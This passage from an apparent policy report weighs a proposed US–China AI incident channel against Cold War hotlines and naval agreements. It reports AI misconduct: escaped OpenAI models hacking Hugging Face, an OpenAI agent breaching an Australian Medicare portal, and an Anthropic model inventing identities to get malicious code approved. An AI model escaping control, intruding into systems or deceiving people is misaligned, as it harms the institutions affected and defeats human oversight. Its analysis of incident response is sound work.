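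The two presidents also agreed on a hotline for cybercrime, which Freeman and McFarland say the governments set up in 2016. Presumably the pledge, not the hotline, gave Obama a reason to hold back the sanctions, since a hotline would have done little to satisfy companies whose designs had been stolen.

So a vague promise of good conduct may be more likely than a hotline to displace harder agreements, because leaders can present it as a solution. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi spoke at the White House in September 2026 of keeping AI "always under human control". A joint pledge in those words would have the same weakness as the pledge on hacking, because the two governments would have to agree on what counts as control and how to tell whether a laboratory had lost it. An incident channel would commit them to much less, but officials can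 at least test whether it works.

### The Chinese version

Chinese critics of hotlines have a different harder agreement in mind. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing sees American interest in crisis lines as a distraction from what it considers the main task, stabilizing the relationship as a whole. On this view, the root cause of the crises is that Washington doesn't accept the legitimacy of China's political system or respect its "core interests", including its claim to Taiwan, and a better hotline wouldn't change that.

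In a 2017 article that the Jamestown Foundation quotes, Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of China's National Defense University wrote that such measures can't resolve "the deeper or more fundamental contradictions" between two sides. They also thought the early proposals had more to do with self-image and winning over international opinion. Their article was about nuclear trust, so they may have meant a wider class of agreements than hotlines.

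A hotline doesn't resolve the dispute over Taiwan, as skeptics point out, and nobody claims that it does. To show displacement, they would need a reason to think that Washington would have changed its position on Taiwan or its view of the Communist Party if it hadn't had crisis lines to discuss. That seems very unlikely, which puts this case in the bottom row of the table above.

Freeman and McFarland point out that China often negotiates new channels just after a crisis. Talks on the presidential phone link followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. In 2014, the Chinese and American militaries signed two nonbinding memoranda after the United States had indicted Chinese hackers. In 2020, a working group on crisis communications followed a year of quarrels in which the two countries expelled journalists and closed consulates. Freeman and McFarland conclude that China values the negotiations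 as a way to repair relations, whether or not it intends to use the resulting channels. If so, hotline talks have let both governments declare a quarrel over without settling its cause, and China has done this as willingly as the United States.

With AI, the root causes would presumably be the two countries' AI race and American export controls on advanced chips. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. But this argument applies to fewer AI incidents than military ones. American surveillance planes fly near China because the two governments distrust each other, but an AI agent can escape through a software flaw even in a country with no enemies. The models that escaped from OpenAI in July 2026 attacked another American company. Better relations with China wouldn't have prevented that escape, though they would make Beijing more willing to believe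 an explanation.

### The opposite worry

R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, warned in May 2026 that talks could expand into binding limits that only the United States would honor. The warning came a week before President Trump met Xi in Beijing.

R Street offers two precedents. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty and then built without limits, while the others had spent years planning their navies around the rules. In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest programs in history. R Street argues that a treaty on AI would run both risks, because AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure and an honest research program looks just like a dishonest one.

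Cheating is a real danger, but neither precedent shows a channel for exchanging information gradually turning into a treaty, and R Street gives no example that does. The naval powers met to limit their navies, and the American delegation proposed scrapping ships on the opening day. It also isn't clear that the treaties hurt the United States as much as R Street suggests. When Japan gave notice that it would leave the naval treaty, the US Navy was still well short of the aircraft carrier tonnage the treaty allowed. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty banning them.

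The biological weapons treaty lacks verification, and is a good argument for including it in other agreements. Negotiators later tried to add it, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies*. The United States objected that inspections would expose secrets without catching cheats. Those who want limits on AI have tried to address the same problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would cap the computation used to train a model and check the cap by tracking AI chips. Chips are a little like tonnage, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. The comparison weakens as developers learn to get more out of the same chips, and the proposal's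 limits on dangerous research are much harder to check.

R Street wants crisis channels with China, and says the Moscow–Washington hotline was valuable for keeping adversaries in contact, not for producing treaties. A channel that worked well and never led to limits on advanced AI would be ideal for R Street, but people who think advanced AI is too dangerous without such limits would consider it a failure.

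Substitution would make a binding limit less likely, and drift would make one more likely. The same channel can't do both to the same agreement, so a critic who raises both objections has a complaint ready for every outcome. The next few years could help to separate them:

| What follows the AI channel | Substitution | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Promising talks on limits stall | Supports it | Counts against it |
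| The governments sign limits they can verify | Counts against it | Supports it, though cheating would be harder |
| The governments sign limits they can't verify | Counts against it, unless verified limits were within reach | Supports it |
| The talks go as they would have gone anyway | Counts against it | Counts against it |

A channel might make states more likely to settle for a weak, unverifiable promise and therefore less likely to agree to a verified limit. Nobody has shown this happening, but the 2015 pledge suggests that it could.

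### Was anything harder available in 2026?

The Trump administration shares R Street's worry. At the Security Council in September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He had already said in February, months before the incident channel, that the United States "totally" rejects such governance (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

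Rejecting global rules doesn't exclude a deal with China alone. But on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic and that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", adding that China felt the same. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues note, apart from the plan for an incident line. It is very hard to believe that Trump would have signed a verified limit that week without the line.

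The line could still matter later if the administration used it to answer demands for something stronger. One such demand came in July, when over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. If officials start telling Congress that the channel with Beijing has dealt with the problem, that will support the substitution argument, which currently lacks this kind of evidence.

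Most of the people who ask for incident notification also ask for more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Security Council a plan in three parts, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out:

- Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
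- Ways for states to assess advanced AI models and verify each other's commitments
- Common standards for testing models, together with a notification system for incidents that affect global security

Roytburg describes these as successive stages, with the alert system last. Xinhua presents them only as areas for cooperation, but *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Amodei asked the Council to start with the narrow agreements. If Roytburg is right about the order, Washington and Beijing have started with the alert system. Amodei's order has some merit, because a government that can already check a rival's models has more reason to believe what the rival reports about them. But verification could take years to build, and incidents are happening now.

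Amodei's opening step may also be harder than he suggests. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. The 1972 treaty already forbids states to develop such weapons with any tool, so a new ban without verification would add little beyond a public announcement. Such a ban is therefore more likely than the notification system to substitute for harder agreements.

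At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels together, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports. IFP wants Washington to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely soon, so he would begin with easy exchanges of information and build up to real technical cooperation. But a government can always accept the easiest item in such a plan and ignore the rest.

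It is unclear whether any campaigners for a treaty, a pause or a ban have publicly argued that hotlines could displace the stronger measures they want, although they have the most to lose if that happens. Amodei, who called in September for companies to pace the development of advanced AI, evidently doesn't think notification competes with slowing down. The suspicion that governments might use talks to stall binding rules appears in Kimmel's account of the hawks, who distrust Beijing more than they distrust AI.

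One harder measure has remained under discussion since the September summit, though it does not involve AI. In October, less than two weeks after the summit produced an AI channel, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was still pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Such visits would require far more of Beijing than a text line does.

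## What AI talks and AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 show

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and held no more for over two years. The American side had hoped for a technical discussion of AI risks and was disappointed. China chose a diplomat responsible for North America to lead its delegation and used the meeting to object to American restrictions on its AI industry. The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting instead of a joint statement.

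That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, treats this agreement as a product of the Geneva talks. That may be right, but the promise was also easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement created no way to exchange information, and formal contact on AI risks then stopped.

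It resumed with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement included no agenda. But before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests that Beijing might have accepted a wider agenda.

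Bessent thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks. They started about 18 weeks later, during a round of trade negotiations just before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

One advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks was that the trade negotiators were already on their eighth round, while the officials who met in Geneva never held a second. But the two governments also use the trade talks to fight over tariffs and chips, and if those talks collapse, the AI channel could end too. Elmgren and Koh wanted to protect the hotline from this kind of political shock.

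### Two versions of one agreement

On September 24, a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China had already published information about the trade talks, and suggested that the reporter ask the responsible department. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the exchange in *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

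Guo neither confirmed nor denied the hotline. He may have been unwilling to announce a result before the presidents had met, or the commerce ministry may have been responsible for the matter. Still, the foreign ministry is one of the two Chinese agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggest could host the line, and its spokesman either didn't know about the agreement or couldn't discuss it.

Both governments confirmed the channel within two days. ChinaTechNews quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". But Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish one, with the next exchange "in November 2026".

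The other difference is what the channel covers. The White House referred to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI incidents".

This is probably just a difference in vocabulary, but a shared definition would prevent misunderstanding. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a duty officer who took the American phrase literally might think the channel didn't cover an ordinary AI agent that had escaped.

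The texts leave much more important matters open, and Bessent has since filled in only a little:

| Open question | September texts | Bessent in November |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An "SI incident" or "AI incident", undefined | A serious incident involving a country's own models |
| Who answers? | Not stated | Not stated |
| How fast must a notice go out? | Not stated | "Promptly" |
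| What must the sender say? | Not stated | Not stated |

The two governments have also agreed only to establish a channel. Nothing they have published obliges either one to send anything over it.

Bessent has described the trigger for a notice in two ways. In September, he proposed notices of AI incidents related to national security, Roytburg reports. In November, he spoke of each country alerting the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The two categories overlap but are not the same. If a Chinese model accidentally shut down an American hospital chain, that would clearly be a serious incident, but officials could argue about whether it concerned national security.

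The November version also assumes that the country whose model caused the incident knows about it first. Suppose a Chinese bank finds that an American agent has been inside its payment system for a week. Beijing would want to ask Washington, which may not know about the intrusion, whose agent it is and whether anyone sent it. A useful channel would let the affected country start the conversation, but Bessent's description mentions only alerts. It also leaves out Ruhl's scenario, in which a runaway system is in a third country and belongs to neither side.

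Real events show how hard it would be to decide which incidents call for a warning to another state. In August 2026, the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. If one of those people had worked for a Chinese software company, American officials could have argued either that they owed Beijing a warning or that nothing serious had happened.

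Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments separately agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. This could cause confusion about who answers, because a malfunctioning AI-controlled drone could be a matter for either channel. If the Pentagon sent its explanation to one Chinese office and the officers watching the drone expected it from another, the message might arrive too late. The sender could avoid this by using both channels.

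### Whether the channel was working by December

Bessent described the channel most fully in a speech in New York on November 10. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which follows the text released by the Treasury, reports three things that he said the two sides expected to do:

- exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release
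- keep human judgment in command of the technology
- establish a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents

More than six weeks after the summit, the channel was still a plan. Bessent gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. In *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for China's state news agency, Xinhua, and mentioned the dialogue but not the channel.

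Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against the security risks of AI, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted this agreement among the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained it. Neither the Chinese account nor the AsiaOne report mentions the incident channel.

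The governments do not seem to have announced since then that the channel has opened or that the round of AI talks due in November took place, though they may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as that round. The channel was very likely not in service in early December 2026. Officials could have begun using it without saying so, but Bessent was promoting the results of the trip on television and would have had good reason to mention a working line.

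That isn't yet a long delay. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement in June 1963, and ten weeks had passed between the September summit and December 5. But the Americans and Soviets had settled the cable's route and the equipment at each end by the time they signed, while Washington and Beijing announced their channel first and left such details for later. The presidents' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December, would be an obvious occasion to settle them.

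Until they do, an American official with urgent news about an AI incident has to use the embassy, the Defense Telephone Link or Bessent's own contact with He Lifeng. A new line was supposed to improve on these routes, which are slow or unreliable.

The dispute over chips could make the channel harder to use even after it opens. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ng (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

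A Chinese official deciding whether to report an escaped model would have to consider how Washington might use the news. If Washington used it to argue for stricter chip controls, China would suffer badly for having been honest. Elmgren and Koh want hotline calls to be free of blame, but either government could still use what it learned from a call elsewhere. The two sides could promise not to cite a notice as grounds for new trade restrictions, but this would be difficult to enforce because Washington could always say it had other reasons.

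### Doubts and support in both countries

In Washington, both Democrats and people who want the United States to win an AI race have expressed doubts. Senator Blumenthal distrusts Beijing as a partner, and his fear of intellectual property theft applies more to the dialogue than to the incident channel. Exchanging methods for testing models before release would bring specialists from both countries together regularly and give them many chances to learn something useful. Notices that an agent has escaped would be rare and could be short, so they would reveal less.

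Senator Cantwell proposed a US–China AI hotline in October, after the two governments had already agreed in September to create a channel. Her proposal was still reasonable if she doubted that the agreement would lead to a working line, or wanted something closer to the link between Washington and Moscow. It at least suggests that the agreement had not satisfied one of the senators most concerned with technology policy.

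Trump's own position has been unclear. Roytburg reports that he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department) on the morning of the summit. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His treasury secretary was negotiating an alert channel with China the same week. Agencies may be slow to staff such a project when they aren't sure how much the president cares about it.

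Before the summit, ChinaTechNews reports, Trump called fears of an existential threat from AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to benefit the United States. This partly supports skeptics who say that neither side will believe the other's messages. But both sides were reacting to public arguments for slowing AI development, which would have been a large sacrifice for both countries. Acting on a notice that lists a runaway agent's network addresses would be a much smaller one, and the receiver can check the notice.

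The Chinese specialists whose views aisafetychina collected around the May summit were mostly in favor of incident communication, with conditions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might take the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. She thought a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred narrow measures:

- technical exchanges on safety testing
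- exercises in which both countries work through AI scenarios
- agreement on terms
- a way to communicate about incidents

The September agreement provides for the last of these before the countries have agreed on terms or held exercises, which may be partly why so much of it is undefined.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supports incident reporting and early warning, provided they are reciprocal. She wrote that China wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone, so the small dispute over "SI" and "AI" could matter. If Washington wrote the list of reportable incidents and asked Beijing to sign it, specialists like Cai would probably object even if they agreed with every item. She also thinks that AI governance must include developing countries and not become a closed club. A US-China hotline does nothing for those countries, although a model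 that escapes in either the United States or China could easily harm a third country.

Others were less interested in the details of a channel. Sun Chenghao proposed starting from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, extending it to Britain, France and Russia and adding specific red lines. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argued that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble at the same time, and that only China and the United States could lead a response. A center at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

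Chinese experts who publish around a summit have a reason to sound hopeful, and all of these comments came before the two governments agreed on the September channel. After that agreement, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. The two governments may want that, but they have not yet named the officials who would do the work, so it is too early to say that they have achieved it. Specialists based in the United States were less hopeful from the start. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang of the University of Memphis called the May summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

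The Chinese government wants more than a hotline. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States should discuss AI rules and standards that could apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The Trump administration has ruled this out. The incident channel is one of the few projects on which their positions overlap, so it has a fair chance of surviving, though neither government seems to consider it a priority.

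### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

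So for about three months, the government apparently didn't know that an American company's agent had been in its system. OpenAI was better placed to find out because it had built the agent. If it failed to notice at first, only better monitoring could have shortened the delay, since nobody had anything to report. But a legal duty to report promptly might have helped if OpenAI noticed in June and didn't tell anyone.

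A line between governments would have sped things up only if American officials knew about the breach before Australian officials did. Even then, they would hardly have needed a special line, because the two countries are close allies and their security officials talk regularly.

A hotline would remove only a small share of the delay in warning another country if companies are slow to report incidents to their own governments. Suppose a company takes 90 days to tell its government about an incident, and officials then need one day to inform the other country. A hotline that cuts this day to an hour reduces the total delay by about 1%. If the law makes the company report within three days, the same hotline cuts the total from four days to just over three, or by about 24%.

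The breach also casts doubt on Elmgren and Koh's high threshold for an AI incident. It angered a friendly prime minister, yet it would probably not qualify because its direct effects were minor.

Beijing would surely have reacted more strongly. If the agent had entered a Chinese health database, and Chinese officials had discovered this on their own three months later, many of them would have assumed that American spies were responsible. By then Washington's explanation would have looked like an excuse. The two governments could agree that any unauthorized access to the other's official systems requires a notice, however small the damage. They might hesitate, since both also break into each other's systems on purpose. Each would want the rule to cover only accidents, and the receiver would still have to take the sender's word that an intrusion was accidental.

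### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's escaped models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company's staff knew it was under attack and fought back. Clement Delangue, its chief executive, told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models for its defense, but the models' safeguards against hacking blocked the requests. The team used an open model from China instead.

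A government hotline would have been little help in those hours because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so there was no foreign ministry to call. The quickest useful message would have gone from OpenAI's security team to Hugging Face's, explaining whose models these were, how they had got in and how to shut them down. OpenAI could have sent it as soon as it realized where its models had gone. Hugging Face also needed a contact at a closed-model developer who had the authority to lift the safeguards for a genuine defender.

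Governments would have had more to do if the models had reached another country. Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face, and the Chinese government would have wanted to know quickly whether the intruders had altered any of those. With an early warning, users could have stopped downloading files until Hugging Face had checked them. Hugging Face could have posted such a warning itself, but a government would have been less likely to miss one sent to it directly.

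If the models had broken into a bank in Shanghai, the bank's engineers would probably have had nobody to call at OpenAI, which does not offer its services in China. They would have told the Chinese authorities, who would have had to reach someone in Washington. That person would then have had to reach OpenAI. A hotline between the two governments would replace the slowest and most politically difficult step, but it would still depend on the bank reporting the attack and on somebody at OpenAI answering at night.

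Washington might persuade an American developer to lift the safeguards for Hugging Face, but it would be very reluctant to ask for the same for a Chinese bank, which would then have an unrestricted American hacking tool. Washington could most usefully offer the technical details of the attack and an assurance that OpenAI was shutting the models down.

### From companies to rival states

The two incidents show more about how news gets out of a company than about how rival states would handle it. OpenAI's agent had broken into an Australian system, and because Australia trusts the United States, its officials could be furious with the company without wondering whether the White House had ordered the breach. If the system had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to consider that possibility, and they might have put their own cyber forces on alert in the meantime.

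Companies and governments also have different reasons for keeping quiet. A company that reports an incident risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation. A government risks sanctions, retaliation and embarrassment, and may also be hiding an operation it ordered. OpenAI's record is therefore a poor guide to how fast the US government would inform China's. A government might be slower, because more officials have to approve the message, or quicker, because it fears a military response.

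Australia can check OpenAI's account in ways that China could not. It can require the company to answer questions as a condition of doing business in the country, and it can ask friendly American agencies to confirm the answers. China has no such leverage over OpenAI and wouldn't trust the agencies, so even if it received the same notice on the same day, it would be much less able to verify it.

Neither incident involved a Chinese developer. China already requires companies to report incidents with general-purpose AI, so a Chinese ministry might well learn of an escaped model sooner than its American counterpart would. But its officials would need permission to tell the United States, and in past crises China's leaders have taken days to decide what to say.

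## What routine contact achieves when a line is not used in a crisis

The proponents' main answer to the record of unanswered calls is the argument from habits and contacts, which Kelly and colleagues at IST made in September 2026. It has three steps:

1. To set up a line, both governments have to name contacts, agree on terms and rehearse.
2. The contacts last, even when relations get worse.
3. In a crisis, someone knows whom to reach, by the line or by other means.

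Any of these steps can fail. If each had an 80% chance of succeeding after the previous one succeeded, the whole chain would succeed only about half the time.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so might prevent accidental escalation. She points out that it includes no verification or enforcement and wouldn't restrain either country's AI development. Whether such contact makes misunderstandings rarer is therefore a fairer test than whether it limits either country's AI.

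The most developed plan for such contact is the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose. It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions of AI risks and incidents
- routinely exchanging information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

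A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones. Godek and Elmgren think the two countries can sustain a dialogue like this if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in it. Several older channels provide evidence about whether they are right.

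### Agreeing on names and terms

The American and Soviet navies had a series of collisions and near misses in the 1960s, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It prohibits harassment such as simulated attacks and shining spotlights on the bridges of the other side's ships, and the two navies review it at annual meetings. Naval staffs negotiated it in just two nine-day sessions, a speed that *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes to the practical nature of the talks.

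They managed this partly by leaving out the hardest question, which was whether to set fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted them, while the US Navy wanted only general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could discuss it again later. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the two sides still hadn't settled it 45 years later. So an agreement can be useful even if it starts with incomplete terms.

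The United States and China took much longer to agree on rules. In January 1998, they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which military officials meet regularly to review incidents at sea and in the air. But the two militaries didn't sign common rules of behavior for such encounters until 2014. They now use those rules at their meetings, and in May 2026 they assessed how well each side had followed them since the previous year, according to *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026).

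The two governments have announced an AI channel without naming contacts or agreeing on terms. Installing a working line, unlike announcing one, would force them to build some of the "bureaucratic scaffolding" that the Asia Society finds missing on both sides, because each government would have to staff its end.

The terms may also be harder to agree on than rules for ships. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a possible danger to both the Communist Party's rule and international security. A Chinese official might therefore want to report an American chatbot that spreads attacks on the party, but few American officials would consider that an incident.

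Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, has suggested starting with general principles. In an interview with Mishra (2024), in *China*, he said Chinese leaders might accept a principle such as keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that officials might then discuss the details more constructively. Five months later, Xi agreed to almost exactly that principle. The discussions Zhao thought might follow took much longer, as officials didn't meet again to talk about AI for nearly two years.

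### Which contacts survive a quarrel

The Moscow–Washington hotline has the most regular traffic of any crisis line. Its operators test it every hour with a neutral text, such as a passage from Shakespeare or Chekhov. The Americans send on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. At that rate, they would have exchanged nearly 250,000 tests by the end of 1991, compared with 11 known episodes of real use.

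Frequent testing keeps the equipment and the operators ready. In 1965, a farmer in Finland plowed through the Washington–Moscow hotline's cable, and hourly tests mean that operators soon notice such a break. But the operators don't get to know anyone who makes decisions. Neither leader used the line during the Able Archer exercise in 1983, even though it was tested regularly.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle messages with more content. They served the INF Treaty and later carried notices under New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. By early 2023, the State Department had counted more than 25,000 of these New START notices, or roughly 2,100 a year. Many were reports that one side had moved a missile or a bomber.

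The exchange continued for a year after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Then President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and in June 2023 Washington stopped sending most of its notices too. The two countries kept warning each other of ballistic missile launches, as a 1988 agreement requires. They probably send no more than a few dozen of those warnings a year, so the traffic must have fallen by well over 90%.

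Launch warnings were probably the most valuable part of US-Russian contact, and they survived when other contact lapsed. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Moscow said it had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed a brief warning through the nuclear risk reduction channel. Biden and Putin had not spoken for more than two and a half years, but both governments still wanted to avoid mistaking a launch for the start of a nuclear attack, so they kept a narrow channel open.

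*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Incidents at Sea Agreement survived an earlier breakdown in relations. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an American ship, the USS Harlan County, was watching Soviet naval exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans accused Soviet ships and planes of violating the agreement eight times in just over two weeks. The annual review was due to open in Moscow on May 12, and American naval leaders considered postponing it for 90 days.

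M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against this because the Soviets might say that the United States had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. He added that the review was the place to complain about violations, so the violations were a reason to hold it. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers were offended and kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued in each of the next three years, and Winkler describes them as cordial.

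Later, the reviews were sometimes several years apart. But the two navies met in July 2017, despite Russia's seizure of Crimea and American legal limits on military cooperation.

China has used the maritime talks in the opposite way, canceling them to express a grievance. It suspended them after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese website about the South China Sea. The two sides had last met in December 2021 and didn't meet again until April 2024, a gap of 28 months that included the balloon crisis of February 2023. An American official told CNN (2024) that the April talks were the first on operational safety since China's cancellations.

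The meetings since then have been regular:

| Meeting | Place | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Hawaii | Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts |
| November 2024 | Shandong | China refused a meeting of defense ministers that month over arms sales to Taiwan |
| April 2025 | Shanghai | Trump announced a new 34% tariff on Chinese goods the same week |
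| November 2025 | Hawaii | Trump and Xi had met in South Korea three weeks earlier |
| May 2026 | Honolulu | Trump had visited Beijing earlier that month |

The dates of the last three come from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025), CGTN (2025) and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). The Shandong meeting is the most encouraging, because China withheld a minister to make its point but let lower-ranking officers keep talking. In 2022, it had canceled the officers' talks as well.

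Routine contacts are supposed to be a backup when a crisis line fails, but in 2022 both failed together. Elmgren and Koh note that China never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link during Pelosi's visit, but that canceling the surrounding military dialogues made the link effectively unusable. In an even more discouraging example from Zhao, Beijing and Taipei opened a high-level hotline in 2015, and Beijing suspended it the next year after Taiwan elected a president who was less enthusiastic about unification.

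Contacts can survive a serious breakdown in relations, but not reliably. The missile notices and the naval reviews gave each side something it needed during a dispute. An AI dialogue could apply Cifrino's reasoning by requiring a meeting within, say, two weeks of any serious incident. Either government could still refuse to attend, but it would give up its best chance to complain.

### Whether incidents became rarer

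Usual estimates put serious incidents between the American and Soviet navies at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s, before the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and about 40 in the year to June 1983, a fall of around 60%. The agreement may not explain the whole fall, because the Vietnam War, which had brought American and Soviet ships close together, also ended in that period. But the Soviet navy was still growing, which should have led to more incidents.

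John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual review meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their planes approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. Lehman served in an administration very hostile to Moscow, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets, though he may have wanted to defend his own navy's program.

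The reviews didn't prevent harassment that a government had decided on. Soviet ships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. In February 2017, a Russian attack plane flew within 200 yards of the destroyer USS Porter at more than 500 knots, and that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane.

The evidence from the Pacific is worse for the routine talks. In October 2023, the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft since the fall of 2021, more than in the whole decade before. The increase had therefore started before China suspended the maritime talks. American officials reported fewer dangerous intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, about five months before the talks resumed. Orders from China's leaders explain this timing better than the talks do. (The Pentagon decides what counts as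 risky, but this wouldn't explain such large changes.)

AI accidents differ from all of these incidents because nobody orders them. Officials at a review meeting can't stop a model from escaping by telling it not to, but they could still address choices people make, such as how quickly a company reports an escape or how it tests its agents before giving them internet access.

### Knowing whom to call

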